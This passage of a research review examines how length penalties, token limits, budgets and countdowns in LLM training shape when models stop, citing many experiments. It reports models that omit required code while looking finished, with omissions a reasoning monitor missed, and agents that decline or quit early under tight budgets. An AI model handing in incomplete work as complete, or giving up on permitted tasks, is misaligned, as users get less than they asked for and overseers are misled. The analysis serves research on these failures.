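Correcting for length in training is of limited use if the evaluation still rewards long answers. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and the win rate is how often the tested model wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested the baseline model against itself with different instructions about length. Its win rate, 50% by definition, rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers.

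They corrected for this with a statistical model of the judge's choices:

probability of winning = sigmoid(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the judge, and the tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. For example, if a model is exactly as good as the baseline but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 1, the length term is 0.76 and the raw win rate is 68%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to 50%.

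With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same instructions. The correlation between the benchmark's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's, which are based on user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

A length-controlled win rate can influence which training method researchers prefer, although it doesn't train a model itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this measure but states that a higher value is not direct evidence of shorter answers.

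### Newer corrections

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, presents SimPO's averaging as a direct remedy for length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO calculates an answer's likelihood, and reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40% shorter. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that process images and text, sets a target margin that grows with the combined length of the two answers, so the margin doesn't depend on which answer is longer. These papers don't show which of the methods commercial developers use in current models.

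Ferrara and colleagues estimate the bias during training instead of fixing a penalty per token. Their method, BA-DPO, adds a learned number to the margin when the preferred answer is markedly longer and subtracts it when that answer is markedly shorter. In a model with half a billion parameters, this number settled at about 0.8. The 600-token answer in the example would therefore start with a margin of about 0.8, compared with 1.5 under Park and colleagues' formula with α at 0.005.

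BA-DPO removed about half of the length that ordinary DPO had added. Park and colleagues' method removed 77% in the small model and 89% in a larger one, but it also made both models give the shorter answer a higher implicit score when two answers differed greatly in length. Both models' answers were still slightly longer on average than before preference training, so a model can score the shorter of two existing answers higher without writing shorter answers itself.

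### When a correction starts to reward brevity

A simple model of the judges shows where removing a length bonus ends and rewarding brevity begins. Suppose they add a bonus of b for every token:

judges' score = perceived quality + b × length

Park and colleagues derive their method from an objective that subtracts α per token from the reward. The result is:

corrected score = perceived quality + (b − α) × length

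If α is smaller than b, padding a response still raises its score. If they are equal, length has no effect on the score. If α is larger than b, the correction becomes a length penalty, like those developers apply to rollouts in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user asks for four things, and a 600-token answer covers all four while a 300-token answer covers only two. If α exceeds b by 0.002, the shorter answer gains 0.6 over the longer one. Judges who notice the missing parts might give the longer answer a lead of 2 for quality, so the longer answer would still win by 1.4. Judges who don't notice would see no difference in quality, so the shorter answer would win by 0.6. If α equaled b, the two answers would tie even with these judges, so training wouldn't favor leaving anything out.

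Overcorrection is therefore most dangerous when judges can't see what is missing and the shorter answers in the data are often less complete. Park and colleagues' formula can make this worse, because it gives extra weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. If a judge preferred a tidy 300-token answer to a 600-token one without noticing that the shorter answer skipped half the request, an α of 0.005 would give that mistake 4.5 times the weight of the correct choice.

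Developers can't find the right α from the judges' choices alone. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if all annotators share a bias towards long answers, their votes look the same as they would if long answers were really better. A developer who treats the whole preference as bias will remove some of the reward for completeness. BA-DPO avoids a fixed penalty, but the developer still has to choose how much of the shared preference to keep. By default, the method uses the original model's behavior as the starting point.

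There is some evidence of overcorrection. When Ferrara and colleagues raised α to 0.02 in the small model, its average answer shrank to 138 tokens, down from 295 before preference training. On pairs where one answer was much longer, the model's implicit score agreed with the annotators only 29% of the time, close to the 27% it would get by always choosing the shorter answer. The model also used more formatting than the ordinary DPO model, so some of the training pressure seems to have shifted from length to formatting. A reward model rated the short answers below those of the original model. But this was a single training run, and that reward model tends to score longer answers higher, so the low rating doesn't show that the answers were incomplete.

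Dubois and colleagues found a clearer case in evaluation, where a length correction gave credit for incomplete answers. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the correction raised it to 25.9% because the formula treated the losses as an effect of length instead of missing content. Limiting how much the formula could attribute to length lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw value. The researchers cut the answers themselves, so the result doesn't show that training has taught a model to produce incomplete work.

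Shorter answers can also be better. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data on technical questions so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. After training on this data, the model wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 before preference training, and simulated judges preferred its answers to those of a model trained on the unbalanced data 57% of the time. Balancing the WebGPT data in the same way removed length as a cue, but the reward model learned little else about what makes an answer good and was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

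None of these experiments provides direct evidence that length control in preference training causes unfinished work. The researchers measured length, win rates and reward scores but didn't check each answer against a list of what the user had asked for. They also mostly tested single answers to chat prompts, where a model has far fewer chances to stop early than in a task with 81 pages.

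## Token limits and budgets during training

Length penalties and preference corrections change how an output is scored. A developer can also restrict the output itself, by cutting rollouts off at a token limit or by giving the model a token budget. The effect on stopping depends on whether the limit is hidden from the model, stated once in the prompt, or shown as a countdown while it works.

### Cutting rollouts off at a limit

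In the simplest arrangement, the system cuts every rollout off at the same token limit and scores what is left:

reward = 1, if a correct answer appears before the limit

reward = 0, otherwise

Below the token limit, length does not affect the reward, and every wrong answer gets 0. The model therefore gains nothing by failing quickly, whereas it would if wrong answers were penalized for length.

A model can earn more reward in training by staying well below the token limit. Suppose the limit is 4,000 tokens and the model can solve a type of problem with either a careful method, which averages 3,800 tokens, or a brief one, which averages 3,200. When they finish, the careful method is right 80% of the time and the brief one 75%. If lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400 tokens, the limit cuts off about 31% of the careful solutions and 2% of the brief ones. With a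 reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or cut-off one, the careful method averages 0.55 and the brief one 0.73, so training favors the less accurate method.

When the limit is 4,000 tokens and a problem needs more, the model can score only by guessing. If one of 16 rollouts guesses correctly after 1,000 tokens and the rest reach the limit, the correct guess has an advantage of +0.94 and each of the others has −0.06.

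In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models on 2,470 competition problems, lowering the limit in stages from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. The training prompt mentioned the limit, but it was the same for every problem in a stage, and the model had no running count of its tokens. After each stage, the researchers chose the version with the shortest outputs among those whose accuracy on older competition problems had fallen by no more than 10% in relative terms.

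| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

All three models did worse on AIME, the hardest of the four benchmarks, than on average. These figures reflect a trade-off, because the researchers chose a selection rule that allowed some loss. Lowering the limit in stages helped DeepScaleR, which reached only 61.7% when training started at 2,000 tokens. It didn't help QwQ-32B, whose accuracy dropped sharply once its outputs fell below a certain length.

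The trained models could still go well past their training limit on hard problems. When the researchers tested the first model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, it averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, almost three times the 2,000 allowed in the last training stage. It had learned to write less in general rather than to stop at 2,000 tokens. Although it had trained only on mathematics, its outputs on GPQA, a set of science questions, shrank from 10,072 to 4,639 tokens. Accuracy there rose slightly, from 32.7% to 34.2%, so the shorter outputs aren't evidence that it was leaving out necessary work.

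Hou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the steps in the model's reasoning to see what training had removed. After training, the model spent a smaller share of its reasoning on re-checking earlier steps and exploring alternatives, and a larger share on calculation. Much of the re-checking had been repetition, but a check occasionally catches a real mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that skipping such steps may slightly reduce accuracy.

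### Why cut-offs reduce accuracy

A cut-off can also reduce accuracy because the training algorithm handles it badly. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 4,000 tokens. They kept the model's original prompt format, so the prompt did not mention the limit. They identified three causes of lost accuracy and proposed a fix for each.

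One cause is noise in the advantages. When the limit removes many answers, rewards vary more within each group. The variance of the advantages was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 16,000. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which then makes the estimates less reliable. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under GRPO, but it began to recover after about 100 steps when the researchers divided by the whole batch's standard deviation instead.

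Another cause is a loss of variety. Training caps how far a single update can raise a token's probability, and tokens that reach the cap stop contributing to the update. Only about 1% of tokens were affected, but they included many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often introduce a check or a new approach. The model's outputs became too uniform, and raising the cap largely prevented this.

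The third cause is that many prompts provide no useful comparison. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because the rollouts were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of prompts, typically easy ones with short answers. The researchers replaced both kinds with prompts that had mixed results. Outputs then shrank quickly and grew back towards the limit, whereas without this step they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

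Liu and colleagues attribute the overly short outputs to easy prompts dominating each batch. This explanation is less certain than the result, because groups with identical rewards have advantages of zero. Even so, the comparison shows that a 4,000-token limit can teach a model to stop long before reaching it.

With all three repairs, average length over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and accuracy rose slightly on every benchmark, including from 55.4% to 55.6% on AIME 2024. When a stronger eight-billion-parameter model was trained with a limit of 6,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, which the researchers attribute to public training data that was too easy for it. They recovered the loss by merging part of the trained model's changes into the original, but this made outputs somewhat longer.

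Wrong answers shortened much more than correct ones. On AIME, the seven-billion-parameter model's wrong answers went from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct answers from 245 to 108. At about 30 tokens per step, a wrong answer now took roughly 3,900 tokens, just under the training limit, even though the test allowed 32,000. This suggests that the model had learned to stay within the limit without being given the number. The researchers interpret the drop as less overthinking. It could also come from the model giving up sooner, but accuracy held steady, so most of the removed steps probably weren't leading to correct answers.

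### Softer treatment near the limit

Scoring a cut-off rollout as a failure can penalize sound reasoning just because it was long. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tests two alternatives, one of which leaves cut-off rollouts out of the update so that running past the limit isn't directly penalized. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%.

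The second alternative adds a penalty that grows as an output approaches the limit:

penalty = 0, up to 16,384 tokens

penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096, between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens

penalty = −1, beyond 20,480 tokens

The system adds the length penalty to a score of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. At 18,432 tokens the penalty is −0.5, so a correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one earns −1.5. An earlier change had brought accuracy to 38%, and it rose to 41% when the researchers added this penalty.

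Because the penalty also applies to wrong answers, giving up can earn a higher expected reward than continuing. If a rollout reaches 16,384 tokens without a solution and the model ends there with a wrong answer, it gets −1. If it needs another 2,048 tokens, continuing has a higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above 25%. If it needs all 4,096, the chance has to be above 50%. *DAPO* discards prompts on which every rollout fails, so training doesn't reinforce the shortest failure on those prompts. On the remaining prompts, a quick failure still scores better than one that runs into the penalty zone.

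### A budget stated in the prompt

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) argue in *HAPO* that giving every problem the same token budget restricts exploration on hard questions and still allows waste on easy ones. Training can also teach a model to follow a budget stated in the prompt, which lets the user choose a different one each time.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this by adding the instruction "Think for N tokens" to each problem, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage produced L1-Exact, which aims to match the requested length:

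reward = correct − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too short or too long. A model that solves a problem early therefore earns more if it keeps writing until it reaches the requested length. A wrong answer also scores higher when its length is closer to the request. Correctness usually affects the reward more than length does, but if the request is 512 tokens, a correct answer longer than about 3,845 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of exactly 512.

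The second stage produced L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum:

reward = correct × clip(α × (requested length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003 and the request is 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.8 at 1,000 tokens, 0.5 at 2,000 and 0.2 at 3,000. A wrong answer always earns 0, so running moderately over budget to reach a correct answer still earns more than stopping on time with a wrong one. Like Arora and Zanette's penalty, this reward encourages the model to shorten solutions that work without encouraging it to fail quickly.

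L1-Exact and L1-Max were both more accurate when they had more tokens, and each doubling of length added a similar amount of accuracy. On AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 12.3% when asked for 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer budget, while L1-Max scored 11.9% and 21.5%. A comparison model trained with a 4,000-token context and no length instruction scored 25.4%. Training also improved short outputs. At about 720 tokens, L1-Max averaged 46.2% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a non-reasoning model of the same size at a similar length.

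One of the paper's examples shows how a short budget can produce a wrong answer that looks complete. The model had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. When asked for 512 tokens, it added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave 625.6 as its final answer without indicating that the work was unfinished. A check could have caught the error. When asked for 3,600 tokens, it added correctly, checked the square root and answered 540. Across many outputs, words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

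On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's mean output length was within about 3% of the requested length, although individual outputs typically missed by more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%. On general reasoning and knowledge tests, mean errors were 21% and 41%. Another 500 training steps cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck think this is because the model matched the requested length more strictly and so was less able to write more on difficult problems.

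At least one commercial developer, the South Korean company Naver, has used this method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the company's reasoning model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and then about 100 with the maximum reward. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

When the prompt gives only a target length, the model has to estimate how much it has already written in order to follow it. This is manageable in a single output of a few thousand tokens. For an agent, whose budget has to last through many outputs and tool results, the developer can show a running count instead.

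### A running countdown

Anthropic calls one such arrangement context awareness. At the start of a conversation, the model receives a token budget equal to its context window, such as 1,000,000 tokens. After each tool call, it receives an update such as "Token usage: 35000/1000000; 965000 remaining". Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to use this information precisely, "persisting in the task until the very end". The documentation doesn't describe the rewards used in that training or compare Claude with models that lack the countdown, so the quotation shows only what the training is meant to achieve.

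A task budget is different because the developer chooses the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a target for an agent's whole run, counting reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model receives a running countdown and is meant to finish gracefully as the budget runs low, for example by summarizing its findings. The budget is advisory, so the model may go over it, but a separate token limit on each request still cuts the output off.

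The copies of the two pages from June 2026 list different models:

| | Context awareness | Task budget |
|---|---|---|
| What the number measures | Space left in the context window | Tokens left in a budget chosen by the developer |
| When it changes | After each tool call | As the model works and reads tool results |
| What happens at zero | The context window is full and output stops | Nothing automatic |
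| Models listed | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic, which develops Claude, warns that a budget that is clearly too small "can cause refusal-like behavior". Its example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest the system accepts, for a coding task that takes several hours. Claude may decline the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals or premature stops to raise the budget before changing anything else. It doesn't report how often these behaviors occur. If the budget really is too small, stopping with a partial result may be the most useful thing the model can do.

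A wrong count can also make a model stop early when it has plenty of tokens left. In many agents, the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request, but Anthropic's countdown counts each token only once. In the documentation's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens has about 81,000 left after three turns, although the program has sent some of the text several times. If the program reports the remaining budget itself and subtracts tokens while still resending the full history, the model receives a number that is too low and wraps up too soon.

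The error can become large in a long run. Suppose an agent has a budget of 300,000 tokens and adds 5,000 in each of ten turns. It has used 50,000 tokens, so 250,000 remain. Over those turns, the program has also resent 225,000 tokens of earlier text. If it subtracts that figure from the budget, it tells the model that only 75,000 tokens remain. A model that wraps up in response is following its instructions correctly, but it leaves work undone and most of the budget unused.

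When the program replaces earlier turns with a summary (compaction), Anthropic's server can no longer count the tokens the agent used before. The program then has to pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown starts again from the full budget.

### How training with a countdown can reward quitting

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested how different rewards affect an agent that can see its budget. They trained models with four and nine billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes requests by writing code that operates simulated apps. Each agent had a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. It saw the total and the exact amount left at every turn, and it could end the task itself.

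Four of the eleven training objectives they compared show how an objective's way of treating overspending changes the incentive to continue. The last column gives how far, in percentage points, each objective's rate of success within budget fell on average below the best rate any objective reached at the same budget.

| Objective | Failure within budget | Success over budget | Failure over budget | Average gap to the best |
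|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunc | 0 | Cut off at the budget, so no success | 0 | 7.56 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 0 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Dual | 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Between −1 and 0 | 2.92 |

All four methods give a score of 1 for success within budget. Trunc did worst. Gate gives the same scores as Trunc, but it lets a rollout continue past the budget, so training can also lower the probability of the steps taken after that point. Dual combines two penalties, one for how often the agent overspends and one for how far it overspends.

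Gate-Neg can make giving up more rewarding than continuing. Suppose an agent has budget left but no usable result. If it continues, it has a 40% chance of succeeding within the budget and will otherwise exceed it. Under Gate, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns 0.4 on average. Under Gate-Neg, stopping still earns 0, but continuing earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training favors stopping.

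Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but they succeeded less often than those trained with Gate. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg may make an agent hesitant near the limit. Their measure of staying within budget ignores whether the task succeeded, so an agent that quits immediately would get a perfect score. They don't report how many failures were early stops and how many were completed attempts that went wrong. They took the objective from the report on Kimi K3, a recent model from Moonshot AI.

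Agents trained with budgets also learned to fit more work into each step. With a budget of ten steps, the nine-billion-parameter agents trained with Gate made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. An agent trained only for task success made about one call per step whatever the budget. The budget-trained agents also adjusted to budgets they hadn't seen in training and to a different set of tasks.

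### When wrapping up pays

An agent near a limit has to choose between handing in what it has and trying to finish. Suppose a partial result would score 0.6. If the agent continues, it scores 1 if it finishes before the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. With a probability p of finishing in time, the average scores are:

stopping now = 0.6

continuing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Continuing has a higher expected reward than stopping only if p, the agent's chance of finishing, is above 60%. An agent with a 50% chance therefore does better in training if it stops, even though a user might have wanted it to try. The cut-off creates this incentive even without a separate preference for brevity.

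The threshold changes with the scores. If finishing earns 1, then:

chance needed = (score for stopping − score after a cut-off) ÷ (1 − score after a cut-off)

| Situation | Score for stopping | Score after a cut-off | Chance of finishing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.6 | 0 | Above 60% |
| Most of the work is done | 0.9 | 0 | Above 90% |
| Part of the work survives a cut-off | 0.6 | 0.3 | Above 43% |
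| All of the work survives a cut-off | 0.6 | 0.6 | Any chance |
| Overspending is punished, as in Gate-Neg | 0.6 | −1 | Above 80% |
| The scorer misses what is undone | 1 | 0 | Continuing never pays |

An agent's incentive to stop early depends as much on what it would lose at a cut-off as on how likely it is to finish. An agent that must submit everything at the end can lose all its work, while one that saves each finished page to disk keeps those pages and has little reason to stop early. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent with a milder limit. After the agent uses up its search calls, it can still reason and answer from what it has found.

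In the last row, the scorer doesn't detect skipped work, which could also happen under a length penalty. A token limit makes this problem worse because it makes continuing riskier, but fixing it requires better scoring.

The calculation shows what training would reward under these scores. Whether a model learns such a rule depends on whether its rollouts include both choices often enough for training to compare them, and on how well the model can estimate its chance of finishing.

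### Two ways a learned rule goes wrong

The rule can fail if the model underestimates how many tokens it has left. Suppose the remaining work will take between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens, with every amount equally likely. The model needs 44,000 tokens for a 60% chance of finishing. With 50,000 tokens left, its chance is 75%, so it should continue. If it estimates that only 35,000 are left, it calculates a 37.5% chance and stops. It then gets a reward of 0.6 instead of an average of 0.75, and the user gets unfinished work.

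An incorrect countdown would cause this mistake. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments the countdown was always accurate, so the agents had no reason to learn to check it. Without a countdown, the model has to estimate how much room it has left, and developers have reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to underestimate this.

The model can also misjudge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to give upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget at each step and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. A more capable model may therefore still stop at the wrong time, although the researchers also found that budget awareness can be trained.

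The rule can also fail when the cut-off no longer exists. Suppose a model learned in training that filling the context window ends the run and loses the work, but its new harness uses compaction, which summarizes the context when the window fills and lets the agent continue. If the summary loses something essential in 5% of runs and the agent otherwise finishes, continuing earns 0.95 on average, while wrapping up when the window is nearly full earns 0.6. A model that still wraps up is wrong about what happens when its tokens run out, even if it counts the remaining ones accurately.

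The two arrangements can occur together. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation lists only Claude Sonnet 4.6 as supporting both context awareness and server-side compaction. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 stops too early. To test that, researchers would have to compare runs in which the model is told that compaction will happen with otherwise identical runs in which it isn't.

### Finding out what a model has learned

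Because the three arrangements teach different things, they respond to different changes after training:

| Arrangement in training | What the model learns | What should change its stopping point later |
|---|---|---|
| A limit it isn't told about | To be shorter in general | More training, since a higher limit has little effect |
| A budget in the prompt | To follow a stated number | A different number |
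| A running countdown | To act on how much room it believes is left | A corrected count, or accurate information about what happens at zero |

Models trained by Hou and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues stayed brief with more than 32,000 tokens available, which suggests that training can make outputs shorter in general. L1's outputs grew and shrank with the number of tokens requested in the prompt, so there is also good evidence that models can learn to follow a stated length, at least small models solving mathematics problems. There is experimental evidence that small agents adapt to an accurate count of their remaining tokens. Anthropic reports in its documentation that Claude wraps up early when the count is wrong, but gives no measurements.

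A commercial model may have been trained under all three arrangements, so a developer can't tell from a single unfinished run why it stopped early. The developer can repeat the task with a higher token limit, then with a larger stated budget, and then with a corrected countdown, changing only one at a time. If the model stops at the same page each time, its estimate of the remaining room probably isn't the reason.

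## When shorter reasoning becomes unfinished work

Most experiments on length training test a model on the kind of problem it trained on. Researchers have to test the model on other kinds of tasks, where they can check for missing parts, to find out whether a model that learned to be brief in mathematics will leave out parts of a different job.

### Trained on mathematics, tested elsewhere

*RL Length Penalty Checkpoints*, a public collection of trained models, reports an experiment of this kind from 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on 2,400 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which penalizes length only in correct answers, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They also trained a control for the same 100 steps with the penalty weight α set to 0.

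The researchers trained the main length-trained version with α at 0.4, then continued training it with α at 0.6 to shorten its outputs further. The shortest outputs used about 15% of the original model's tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025 appeared to hold up in the main run, but the researchers made only one attempt at each of the 30 problems per check, so they could have missed a loss of several percentage points.

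### A shortcut chosen at the start

In one test, the researchers gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original Qwen3-4B recited the text, checked each word, and was right in 94% of attempts. The version trained with α at 0.4 was right in 84%. In half of its wrong answers, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors. When prompted to think step by step, it went back to checking each word.

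With 100 attempts per model, wrong answers rose from 6 to 16. About 8 of the 16 came from checking by paragraph, so this shortcut could explain most of the increase but not all of it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few percent of the time, which is modest evidence when researchers try several tests. Every attempt used the same text. The comparison was also with the original model rather than the control, so the mathematics training itself may have contributed.

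The model's reasoning began with a decision to work by paragraph. A model whose end token had simply become more likely would instead sometimes stop partway through a word-by-word check. If the end token gained an extra 0.01% chance at every position, a 2,500-token check would break off early about 22% of the time, and a reader could see where the list ended.

A model that decides to check a text by paragraph completes its plan. If the text has 20 paragraphs and the model writes 15 tokens about each, the check takes 300 tokens instead of 2,500, and every paragraph gets a verdict. A higher token limit wouldn't help, because the plan doesn't need more tokens. Asking the model whether it has finished might not help either, since it has done everything it planned. An instruction about the method, given before the model started, did change its behavior.

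Training may also affect the initial choice more easily than the end token. If one plan leads to short rollouts and another to long ones, the words that introduce the short plan repeatedly receive its positive advantage. The end token was already likely under either plan because it follows a finished answer. This is an inference from how training assigns credit, and the experiment didn't measure it. On a long job, the same kind of choice could have much worse consequences. An agent that decided at the outset to review only a sample of the 81 pages in its task could leave most of them unread without stopping partway through its plan.

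Models can also take shortcuts without length training. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes how researchers cut short the reasoning of two Qwen3 models by inserting text that made them answer. The models became less consistent, and the researchers suggest that limited reasoning may lead models to rely on superficial cues. In the spelling test, however, the model chose the quicker method without anyone cutting its reasoning short.

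### Missing code

In the spelling test, the model covered the whole text, though too coarsely, so the test isn't a clear case of stopping early. A coding test came closer to one. The model received a class, a block of code containing several functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update every reference to it and return the full, working code. The researchers ran each task 50 times with the original model, the control and a heavily compressed version from the run with α at 0.6.

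The compressed model's accuracy fell sharply on two tasks. It wrote the standalone function correctly, then copied the class up to where the extracted method had been. It often stopped there, leaving out the remaining methods.

None of the later methods needed any changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method had to refer to the new function, the compressed model's performance fully recovered. One simple explanation is that the model stops writing after the last necessary edit, so it leaves out unchanged code at the end but continues past unchanged code when another edit follows.

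The researchers conclude that the model made all the critical changes and kept to the essence of the task. That is reasonable if a programmer copies the changes into the original file by hand. But the user asked for the full code. If a program replaced the old file with the answer, the missing methods would be lost and any code that called them would break. The model stopped before supplying everything the user asked for, so this is an early stop even though the hardest part of the work was done.

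Another language model read the chains of thought and couldn't detect the omissions, so a developer who monitored only the reasoning would miss them. A simple comparison of the methods before and after would reveal them.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence that the length penalty caused the omissions. The researchers examined these two tasks closely because accuracy had dropped on them, so the tasks don't show how common the problem is. The compressed model came from a run without the term that normally keeps a model close to its original version. They tested it after 60 steps of that run, and training collapsed at around step 90. The compressed model had 160 training steps in total, while the control had only 100, with that term switched on. Some of the missing code may therefore be an early sign of collapse rather than a typical effect of a length penalty.

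The mathematics training could still plausibly have led to the missing code. Repeating text from the problem rarely makes a mathematics solution more correct, so a length penalty favors leaving it out, but this coding task required repeating text. To test this explanation, researchers could train matched models with and without the penalty and ask them to reproduce long passages with different amounts of editing.

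### Shorter refusals and unchanged chat ratings

The researchers also gave their models 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception. Length training made blunt refusals more common in all three models. Their figures imply increases of about five percentage points for Qwen3-4B, eight for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and three for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Refusals with an explanation became less common, while overall compliance changed only slightly, and the direction varied by model. The training mostly made refusals shorter rather than more frequent. These shorter refusals aren't unfinished work, because the model never took on the task.

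*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that other ways of making models more efficient, such as removing parts of a model or compressing its working memory, rarely increased refusals. Instead, the models more often tried to comply with harmful requests and failed. A test that records only whether a harmful request succeeded would not distinguish these failed attempts from refusals.

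To test ordinary chat, the researchers compared the α = 0.4 version with the control on 100 requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations. A judge model rated the responses for confident false claims, confusion, a hostile tone and the wrong amount of information, and the two models' ratings were very similar. This comparison was better controlled than the coding test because both models had the same number of training steps.

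With 100 requests, however, the researchers could detect only fairly large differences. If length training caused an omission in 2% of answers, it would show up about twice. The judge also counted too little information and too much information as the same fault, so the total could stay the same if length training made the first more common and the second less common. The judge had no list of required parts to check, and each conversation had only one turn.

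### How well brevity carries over to other tasks

Larger experiments provide stronger evidence that brevity itself carries over to other tasks. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi on mathematics alone. They penalized length only on problems where all eight rollouts were correct, and only in rollouts longer than the median for that problem. The trained model also wrote less on tasks that weren't part of the training:

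| Benchmark | Type of task | Change in length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | −31.7% | −1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | −34.8% | −0.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | −33.4% | +1.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | −22.8% | +0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | −31.8% | +3.7 |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −22.1% | −1.3 |

IFEval is the most relevant of these benchmarks because it checks whether an answer meets explicit requirements in the request. Its score rose slightly even though the outputs were more than a fifth shorter. On LiveCodeBench, shorter outputs also let the model finish some programs, because about 18% of the outputs that had previously hit the token limit now fit within it.

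Models trained on mathematics with two other methods had similarly good results in other subjects. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) reduced token use on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, by 36.3% without changing accuracy. In *ExpThink* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote less while its accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 16.0% to 25.4%. A model trained to be brief can therefore write much less and still do the required work on many tasks.

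How much accuracy a model loses may depend on how strongly training penalizes length. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that a larger penalty shortened outputs faster but also made accuracy fall faster, and that accuracy also fell on mathematics competitions outside the training set. Shorter answers tended to be correct more often early in training, but this relationship weakened as training continued, so a penalty that at first removed repetition could later remove useful work. The missing code came from a model trained with α set to 0.4 and then 0.6, whereas Li and colleagues left half of the correct rollouts unpenalized and stopped training before accuracy collapsed.

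Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, found small losses in accuracy with a penalty aimed at unnecessary checking. Their reward penalizes only the text after the first correct answer. In one version of their method, Qwen3-8B's average output over seven benchmarks fell from 8,298 to 5,918 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. The trained model also made fewer checks using a different approach to the problem, which the researchers think may affect its performance.

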